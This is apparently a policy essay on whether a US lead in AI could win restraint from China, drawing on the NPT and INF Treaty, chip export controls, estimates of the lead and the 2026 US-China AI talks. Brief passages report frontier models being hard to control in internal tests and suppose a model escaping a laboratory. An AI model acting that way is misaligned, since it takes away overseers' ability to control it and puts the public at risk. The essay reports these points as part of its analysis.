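The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been a success by most standards, and American strength was part of the reason. West Germany, Italy and Japan could all have built bombs but had American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan began working toward nuclear weapons, Washington was able to make them stop, largely because they depended on it for their defense. Countries also gained from their neighbors' restraint, which may be why members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, even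 though the nuclear powers still had thousands of weapons and had not met their disarmament commitments.

The main rivals of the United States did not give up the bomb in return for reactors. China, the most relevant case, tested its first bomb in October 1964, even though it was very poor, had lost Soviet technical help, and had been through a severe famine during the program. The United States had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons by then. American leaders had hinted at using them against China during the Korean War and again over Taiwan, which helped convince Mao Zedong that China needed its own. In 1963 American officials considered attacking the Chinese program and sounded out Moscow, but the Soviets were not interested and no attack followed. China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five countries entitled to keep their bombs.

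A huge American lead in nuclear weapons seems to have been one of China's reasons for starting a nuclear program, and it did not stop China from finishing it. In fairness to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, nobody offered China a serious deal before 1964, since Washington did not recognize its government. A lead in superintelligence might also be harder to ignore than a stockpile of bombs that the United States was reluctant to use.

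The American and Soviet delegations put forward identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967 because both countries wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, so it's also misleading to treat the treaty as something the United States got from a rival. The AI equivalent would be for the United States and China to agree on what they could each build, and then to offer other countries a share of the benefits for not building the same systems. Amodei's coalition could well use such an offer to win over India or Brazil. Aschenbrenner wants to make it to China, which would be like asking the Soviet Union to give up its bombs for help with power stations.

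### The INF Treaty of 1987

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at western Europe with the SS-20. It carried three accurate warheads and could hit most western European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. It was also mobile, so NATO would struggle to find it. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Washington was not very worried at first, because its long-range missiles could cover the same targets. But the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in 1977 that the Soviet advantage in Europe was growing just as the superpowers were about to agree on equal long-range forces.

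NATO (1979) combined a threat with an offer in its announcement of December 12, known as the dual-track decision. The United States would put 572 new single-warhead missiles in Europe: 108 fast Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles. At the same time, it would invite the Soviet Union to negotiate equal limits on weapons of this kind. The first missiles would not arrive until late 1983, so Moscow had four years to reach an agreement. NATO also said it would review how many missiles it needed in light of what the talks achieved.

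NATO was responding to a Soviet deployment and, as it complained in its announcement, was behind in this class of weapon. Even a cut that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suggested in 1985 would have left 243 SS-20s in Europe with 729 warheads, more than NATO planned to deploy. The case is therefore good evidence for matching a rival, but weaker evidence about what happens when one side is far ahead.

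The talks began badly. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own. Most analysts expected Moscow to refuse, and some of the plan's supporters in Washington seem to have liked it for that reason. The Soviets instead proposed a limit of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French weapons counted in the Western total. That would have left no room for the new American missiles. In 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. The compromise met opposition in Washington and got no support in Moscow.

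Soviet leaders hoped that huge protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment. The host governments went ahead anyway, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on November 23, 1983, as the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. He soon stopped insisting on counting British and French weapons. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986 he agreed to remove all these missiles from Europe, and in July 1987 he agreed to eliminate them everywhere. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

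The INF Treaty's inspections were far stricter than those in any earlier nuclear treaty. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). Inspectors then checked the lists, watched the destruction and made visits at short notice. Each side could also watch the gates of one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes proposals, mostly from the Soviet side, for even more intrusive inspections. The Soviet government, one of the most secretive in the world, had changed its mind about inspectors within a few years, which is encouraging for verifying an AI agreement with China. Washington, however, was reluctant to let Soviet inspectors move freely around its sites.

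### Was it the missiles or Gorbachev?

Americans were arguing about this before the Senate approved the treaty. In January 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Ends Define Means as Candidates Battle Over Who Won Missile Debate* reported that most Republicans credited American strength, while most Democrats said the Soviet economy could no longer sustain the Cold War. Kieninger's study of the diplomacy of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, explains that Shultz thought a build-up had to come before a treaty because the Soviets would not otherwise reduce their SS-20s.

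Good evidence supports Shultz's view. Before the Americans had missiles to trade, the Soviet Union had little reason to scrap any. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that it eventually preferred losing all its missiles to facing the Pershing II, which it feared could reach Moscow within minutes and kill its leaders. Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. By the end of 1984, a year after the deployment started and several months before Gorbachev took over, Moscow was also signaling that it wanted to resume talks.

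Gorbachev's advisers denied that the build-up had much effect. One of the closest, Anatoly Chernyaev, thought it had perhaps played no role at all. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* sets such denials against the claims of Reagan's admirers. Neither group is neutral, since Soviet officials would not want to admit they had given in to pressure and American officials would like to think their policy had worked. Leffler's *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) argues that Reagan contributed more by winning Gorbachev's trust than by building up weapons.

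Savranskaya and Blanton add that Soviet thinking began to change well before the American missiles arrived. War plans assumed that Soviet and allied armies would advance 150 kilometers a day across Europe. Secret studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they would advance less than 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. If a nuclear war in Europe could not be won, the SS-20s were less useful than they seemed.

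Gorbachev also gave away more than he had to. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 239 SS-23s, a new missile it had tested only to 400 kilometers, although the ban started at 500. Gorbachev agreed to this without consulting his top military adviser, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who joined the meeting only after the subject had changed. The defense minister called the concession a "state crime". Weeks later, a West German pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace the minister. His wish to end the arms race and rescue the economy, rather than fear of the Pershing II, explains why he took such risks at home.

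The missiles probably made a deal possible and brought Moscow back to the table, but Moscow accepted zero because of Gorbachev. Before he took power, the missiles had led to a walkout and a year without talks. If they hadn't been deployed, he might still have cut some SS-20s to save money, but the United States would have had much less to offer him for the rest. A strategy that depends on American strength may therefore also need a Chinese leader who wants to leave the race for reasons of his own, which Washington can't arrange.

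The part of Reagan's build-up that most resembled a bid for a decisive lead was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles from space. If it had worked, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without fearing retaliation. Leffler disputes that SDI won the Cold War but acknowledges that many Soviet officials and soldiers have said it did. SDI certainly hindered this treaty, because at Reykjavik the Soviets would agree on missiles in Europe only as part of a package that limited SDI, and the Americans rejected that package. Gorbachev separated the two issues in February 1987. By then Soviet scientists had helped persuade him that SDI would not work, and an adviser had warned him that time was running out to reach agreements with Reagan. SDI threatened the Soviet deterrent and delayed the treaty until the Soviets stopped believing in that threat, whereas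 a limited deployment that matched a Soviet one helped to produce the treaty.

### Timing, defenses and inspections

| | Washington Naval Treaty | NPT | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the offer came | Before the United States had finished its new ships | After the main rivals had their own bombs | Together with the decision to deploy |
| What the stronger countries gave up | 30 American ships, and new bases in the western Pacific | Technology, and a promise to negotiate on disarmament | 846 American missiles |
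| How the weaker side could still defend itself | A navy that was strong in its home waters | Often an ally's nuclear protection | Thousands of long-range nuclear weapons |
| Whether others could see cheating | Mostly, without inspectors | Yes at declared sites, less well elsewhere | Yes, with intrusive inspections |
| What became of it | Lapsed at the end of 1936 | Still in force | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |

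Hughes and NATO both made offers without waiting for a commanding lead. They bargained with the strength they expected to have, and said early on what the other side could do to prevent it. Acheson did not do this in the 1950s, and neither does Anthropic's 2028 paper.

Washington could try a dual-track approach to AI by publishing a schedule for tightening chip controls and expanding American compute, along with the Chinese commitments that would lead it to stop. Stopping the chip controls would be easier, because the government can suspend its own rules. Promising to halt data centers that private companies are building for their customers would be much harder, a problem NATO did not face because the missiles it offered to cancel had no private buyers.

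Japan and the Soviet Union could also risk signing because neither would be defenseless afterwards. Bohlen and colleagues call the superpowers' long-range weapons "strategic insurance", and think neither superpower would have made such dramatic concessions without them. China's nuclear deterrent could provide the same insurance in a deal on AI. But if Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right that the deterrent would not hold, China would be accepting a much riskier bargain than Katō and Gorbachev did.

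Verification would be harder too, even if inspectors could count every chip. A country can prove that it has destroyed a missile by doing so in front of inspectors, but if it deletes a trained model, it has no simple way to prove that it did not keep a copy.

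## Chip controls and the size of the American lead

American policy since October 2022 is the best evidence on whether the United States can get far enough ahead in AI to try the strategy, which none of the historical cases can show. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It did not offer to lift the restrictions if China slowed its AI work, so the policy tests the strategy's first two steps but not the third.

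### How the controls work

The main rule requires a license to sell China any chip whose computing power is above a limit. Regulators calculate that power by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do in a second by the length of the numbers it works on, so that chips designed for short or long numbers face the same test.

The first version of the rule also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, responded by making versions for China that had the same computing power but slower connections. The Commerce Department extended the rule to those chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the computing power of its flagship H100 but more fast memory, so it was still good at running finished models.

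The rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, which nearly all of them use. This is why Taiwan's TSMC cannot legally make advanced AI chips for Huawei, China's main designer of such chips.

The controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to work but may matter more. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell China a machine that does this. So China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to print some layers several times on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers this memory the tightest limit on Huawei's production.

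### Loosening and tightening since 2025

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts top AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | It closes the gap that let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | It announces limits on chip sales to most of the world |
| April and May 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20 and scraps the worldwide limits |
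| July and August 2025 | It allows the H20 again, for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | It announces that it will allow sales of the H200 |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access and requires licenses for five more countries |

In 2025 the Trump administration began to treat access to chips as something to trade. President Trump called the H20 obsolete and, as Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* recounts, asked for 20 percent in return for approving it. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said instead that the sales had to resume to get China to restart shipments of rare earths and magnets. Approving the H200 was a bigger concession because the chip has more than six times the computing power of the H20. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved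 for China.

Under the strategy, China gets benefits in return for restraint in AI. In these deals, the United States instead gave up part of its advantage in return for magnets and a share of Nvidia's sales, and China did not have to limit its AI. China was also reluctant to buy the chips. Its internet regulator told ByteDance and Alibaba in September 2025 to stop buying another of Nvidia's weakened chips, and its customs officers at first blocked the H200.

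On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), relaying CNN, reports that the rule restricts exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Washington cited a high risk that chips would reach China through these countries. All five would have faced limits under the rule that the administration scrapped in 2025.

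EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19. It may not last, because the administration was divided over chip sales. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), attributed the rule partly to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. A policy that has changed direction this often is unlikely to convince Beijing that it can never catch up.

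### Smuggling, overseas data centers and distillation

Smugglers buy restricted chips through companies in third countries and ship them on to China. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Trade records also show signs of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

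Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Nvidia alone should ship more than ten times that total in 2026. Smuggling is therefore very important to China's AI companies, but it cannot bring them level with American ones.

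Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so selling China a million H200s would increase its compute by around half.

A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers. Epoch AI explains that this was generally permitted until November 2026, and its estimate of smuggled chips excludes these rentals. The new rule requires a license for new shipments, which makes it harder to build more of these data centers but does not remove the chips already there.

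Distillation gets around the controls in another way, because the American company has already paid for most of the compute. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use it to avoid building their own data pipelines. Distillation is hard to stop without inconveniencing customers, because a lab copying a model and a company using it heavily both send a very large number of questions.

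### How many months ahead?

Independent evaluators estimate the lead by giving many models the same tests and combining each model's results into one score. They then find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, which a Beijing company released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In the spring, CAISI (2026) had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

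Three other comparisons cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones on its general capability index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests, eight of them private.

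| Evaluator | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI | Both of these models, on hacking | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |

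The lead looks much smaller on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* cites Stanford's AI Index as showing that the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percent behind in March 2026. That percentage is misleading because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference in points matters. If the leading model has about 1,500 points, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answers around 56 percent of the time. Figures in Fortune (2026) put the gap in May 2023 at more than 300 points, enough for voters to prefer the leading model's answers about 85 percent of the time. The gap has narrowed a lot, but voters may not notice differences that matter in hard technical work.

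In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models on one of Arena's coding rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind as out of date. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to gain the ability to run any program, which is the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 did not do this with any of them.

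Public tests can understate the leader's advantage because the answers may leak into training data and easy tests leave the leader no room to score higher. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and the top American models all scored above 94 percent on advanced high school mathematics problems. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

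By late 2026 the evidence was still mixed. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. But Moonshot's next model took only 93 days to match one proprietary American system, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It still trailed the best system by 11 to 12 points on another index.

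The estimates put the American lead in publicly available models at roughly four to nine months, well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. The real lead may be longer, because American labs have stronger models that they have not released. The estimates are also based on how long ago American companies had models as good as China's are now, and nobody can know how long China will take to match today's best American model until it does.

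### The lead in chips and money

The United States is much further ahead in compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 reports that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures probably come from McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, so it is useful to check them against independent estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce 3.8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia,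 or at most about 6 percent allowing for uncertainty, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure for 2026. The 2027 figure is plausible too, because Epoch AI thinks the percentage could be around 1 through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory.

But the 4 percent figure is a ratio of two companies' production, so it does not measure China's share of usable compute. China also has Nvidia chips that it bought legally, smuggled or rents abroad, and it has chip designers other than Huawei. In the United States, Google and Amazon also make their own chips. The seven-to-one ratio in Epoch AI's national figures is a better guide, although it leaves out some of the chips that Chinese companies rent.

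The gaps in investment and revenue are also large. CIW puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but warns that Chinese state funds make the comparison unreliable. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

The United States has seven times China's compute but leads by only about half a year, partly because American compute is divided among competitors. In explaining an earlier scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It argued that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in a single project. Published research and distillation also narrow the lead by spreading what the leader has learned.

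### What a lead of 6, 12 or 24 months means

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer tasks.

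If both countries improve at this rate, a lead of *m* months is a gap of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6.

| Lead | Doublings | Gap in task length | Follower's task length when the leader reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | About 3 times | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | About 10 times | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times | 16 minutes |

The current lead of four to nine months would be a gap of about two to six times in task length. If task lengths doubled only every seven months, a 12-month lead would be a gap of about three times rather than ten. Faster progress makes the same lead in months a larger gap, which is one reason supporters want to secure the lead before AI speeds up AI research much further.

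A hundredfold gap in task length does not imply a hundredfold military advantage, and a country whose AI can finish only 16-minute tasks could still have a working nuclear deterrent. METR mostly tests software work, and its task lengths assume a 50% success rate, which is too low for an army to rely on. The measure also excludes how many copies of a model a country can run, how well its forces use them, and how many drones and missiles its factories can make.

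Averages can also hide an important advantage in one field. Kimi K3 beat American models on an Arena ranking but failed to produce any browser attacks of the most serious kind. For an intelligence agency, an advantage in such attacks could matter more than the overall gap in months, at least until the other side catches up or fixes its software.

There is therefore no agreed threshold for a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner thought even a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion, while Amodei assumed three years in his comparison with medieval swordsmen. Anthropic says a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enormously advantageous but does not base that figure on what China could or couldn't resist. Like Acheson in the 1950s, a government following the strategy would have no obvious point at which to stop building its lead and make its offer.

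### Did the controls hold China back or push it forward?

On the first reading, a shortage of chips keeps Chinese labs from catching up. Anthropic reports that the labs' executives say this, and that one at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". SemiAnalysis found that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware. China has plenty of electricity, so more chips would help it quickly. TIME points out that this energy advantage could become critical if the United States relaxed its controls or China made more of its own chips.

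On the second reading, the controls gave China a reason to stop depending on the United States. With Nvidia cut off, customers who would probably have preferred its chips bought from Huawei instead. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, which expects China's AI processors to break free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028.

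Huawei depends more on foreign parts than its sales suggest, though. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will support only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes this year. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China could supply it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

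It is also hard to know how much of China's push for self-sufficiency the controls caused. Beijing had launched large chip programs years before 2022, as Anthropic notes. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that selling China more chips would not slow these programs, because Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips by keeping American ones out. China's refusal of Nvidia chips in 2025 supports this argument, but the United States had cut off supplies several times by then, which may well have made China unwilling to depend on them again.

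China's restrictions on rare earth exports are a clearer case of retaliation. These metals go into magnets for cars, missiles and many other machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several of them and for magnets, and some foreign car factories ran short within weeks. American tariffs were the immediate cause, but the shortage gave Beijing something to trade for chips. In October it announced much wider restrictions after Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and both governments suspended these measures in a truce a few weeks later. The strategy relies on controlling a scarce input, but as long as China also controls one, Washington cannot tighten its chip controls without risking harm to American industry.

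Chinese companies have also won customers abroad with cheap open-weight models. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security that appeared in translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), puts China three to 12 months behind the United States. It found that Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones on one marketplace and were spreading into manufacturing, energy and cars. Chip shortages may have encouraged Chinese companies to release model weights, since a company that cannot serve the whole world from its own data centers can let customers run its models on theirs. Releasing model weights also makes commercial sense because a customer who distrusts an unfamiliar Chinese company may still try a model that keeps all data in house.

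Chip controls could both leave China short of chips and push it toward independence, and the two readings are compatible if they apply to different periods. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. If superintelligence arrives this decade, China's chip shortage will probably matter more than its push for independence. If it takes longer, the United States may have helped create a competitor that it can no longer cut off from advanced chips.

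### Has anyone spent the lead on caution?

Supporters want a lead partly to allow time for safety work. The clearest example of caution so far is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without help, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who used it to repair their own systems. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

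A lead of a few months was useful here, though far from decisive. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If a Chinese lab had published a model like this first, attackers and defenders would have got access to it on the same day. Anthropic makes a similar argument about what the Chinese government could have done with such a model.

Anthropic delayed a release but kept developing more powerful models, and in June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. The restricted release is therefore not an example of the buffer that Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe, which would require a developer to stop or slow its research while it checked whether its systems were under control.

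The delay was also short for reasons that had little to do with China. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's two hacking tests, though much worse on the other. A single company's buffer is its lead over the next American company. If Anthropic were seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of OpenAI, a three-month pause would let the United States keep its lead but put Anthropic two months behind OpenAI, and Anthropic might lose customers and investors. Even if chip controls widen the American lead over China, they do not solve this problem. The companies would have to slow down together, either by choice or because the government made them.

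On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

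This could become the first large use of the buffer, but holding back a product does not necessarily slow the race. A company can keep a model from customers and still use it to write code and design the next model, in which case the lead grows while the public sees a pause. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Hidden American models would also make it harder for the Chinese government to judge how far behind it is, and would be more likely to alarm it.

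There is also some sign of caution on the trailing side. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of its upgraded Kimi model, launched in October 2026, to carry out cyberattacks. China Daily is a state newspaper, and three months earlier Kimi K3 had not refused to help with attacks when the British and American institutes tested it. But if the limit is real, a company that was behind gave up a useful ability without first being defeated.

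## The US–China AI talks of 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and the American official closest to the talks, said the US lead had made them possible. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent told CNBC on May 14, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he told the Economic Club of New York in June that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead".

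Bessent's claim is narrower than Anthropic's, which is that talks go best from a large lead. He was explaining why talks had begun when the American lead in public models was well under a year. The results of 2026 therefore show what China would agree to when the United States was modestly ahead, but not what it would concede if the American lead were decisive.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The plan in May was to agree on best practices for keeping criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors away from the most powerful models. AI companies might, for example, check who their customers are before giving them a model that can break into computers. A month earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how good such models had become, and American banks were hurrying to fix their software.

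Little came of the plan over the summer. The official American summary of the summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef exports and rare earths but does not mention AI. In September, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI.

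Even a plan to talk divided American politicians, though not along party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported it, and that Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Senators who share that worry would object even more to a treaty with inspectors.

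On September 20, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Officials from both governments had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

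Xi came to Washington a few days later, and this time both governments put the results in writing. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's statement covered the same two points and added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

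The channel could be valuable, but the governments left hard questions about how it would work open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because reporting an incident is embarrassing and possibly dangerous. A government that admits a model has escaped from a laboratory also reveals what the model can do and how weak the laboratory's security was. Without an agreed threshold, it has an easy excuse not to report the incident.

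Washington and Beijing started with alerts. Amodei had suggested to the UN Security Council that week that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and then build a global alert system.

On November 10 Bessent described his hopes for the next stage of the dialogue. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the Treasury's text of his speech, lists the alert channel and two kinds of information the countries expected to exchange: how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command of them. The exchange on testing would be useful even if it went no further, since few Chinese labs publish any safety results.

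Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They agreed only on a phrase, which doesn't limit either country without a definition.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This is the only result of the year that limits how a state may use its AI. It is also vague, at least as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If it covers every military decision, it would rule out a drone that picks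 its own targets. Bessent's later wording, that a human must be involved in launching a major operation, would allow that drone once the operation had begun. "Involved" could mean anything from weighing the options for a day to approving whatever the computer recommends.

Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts. China's record of the Shenzhen meeting is short, so the evidence for the broader understanding comes largely from Bessent's description. Neither government gives up much by agreeing to the broader understanding, because neither is likely to want a machine to start a war on its behalf.

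| Date | Result | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| May | A plan to discuss keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Talks |
| September | The Super Intelligence Dialogue | Talks |
| September | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Joint risk measure, with the details still to settle |
| November | "Minimum guardrails" | Talks, until someone defines them |
| November | Humans involved in military decisions | Limit on use, as Bessent described it |

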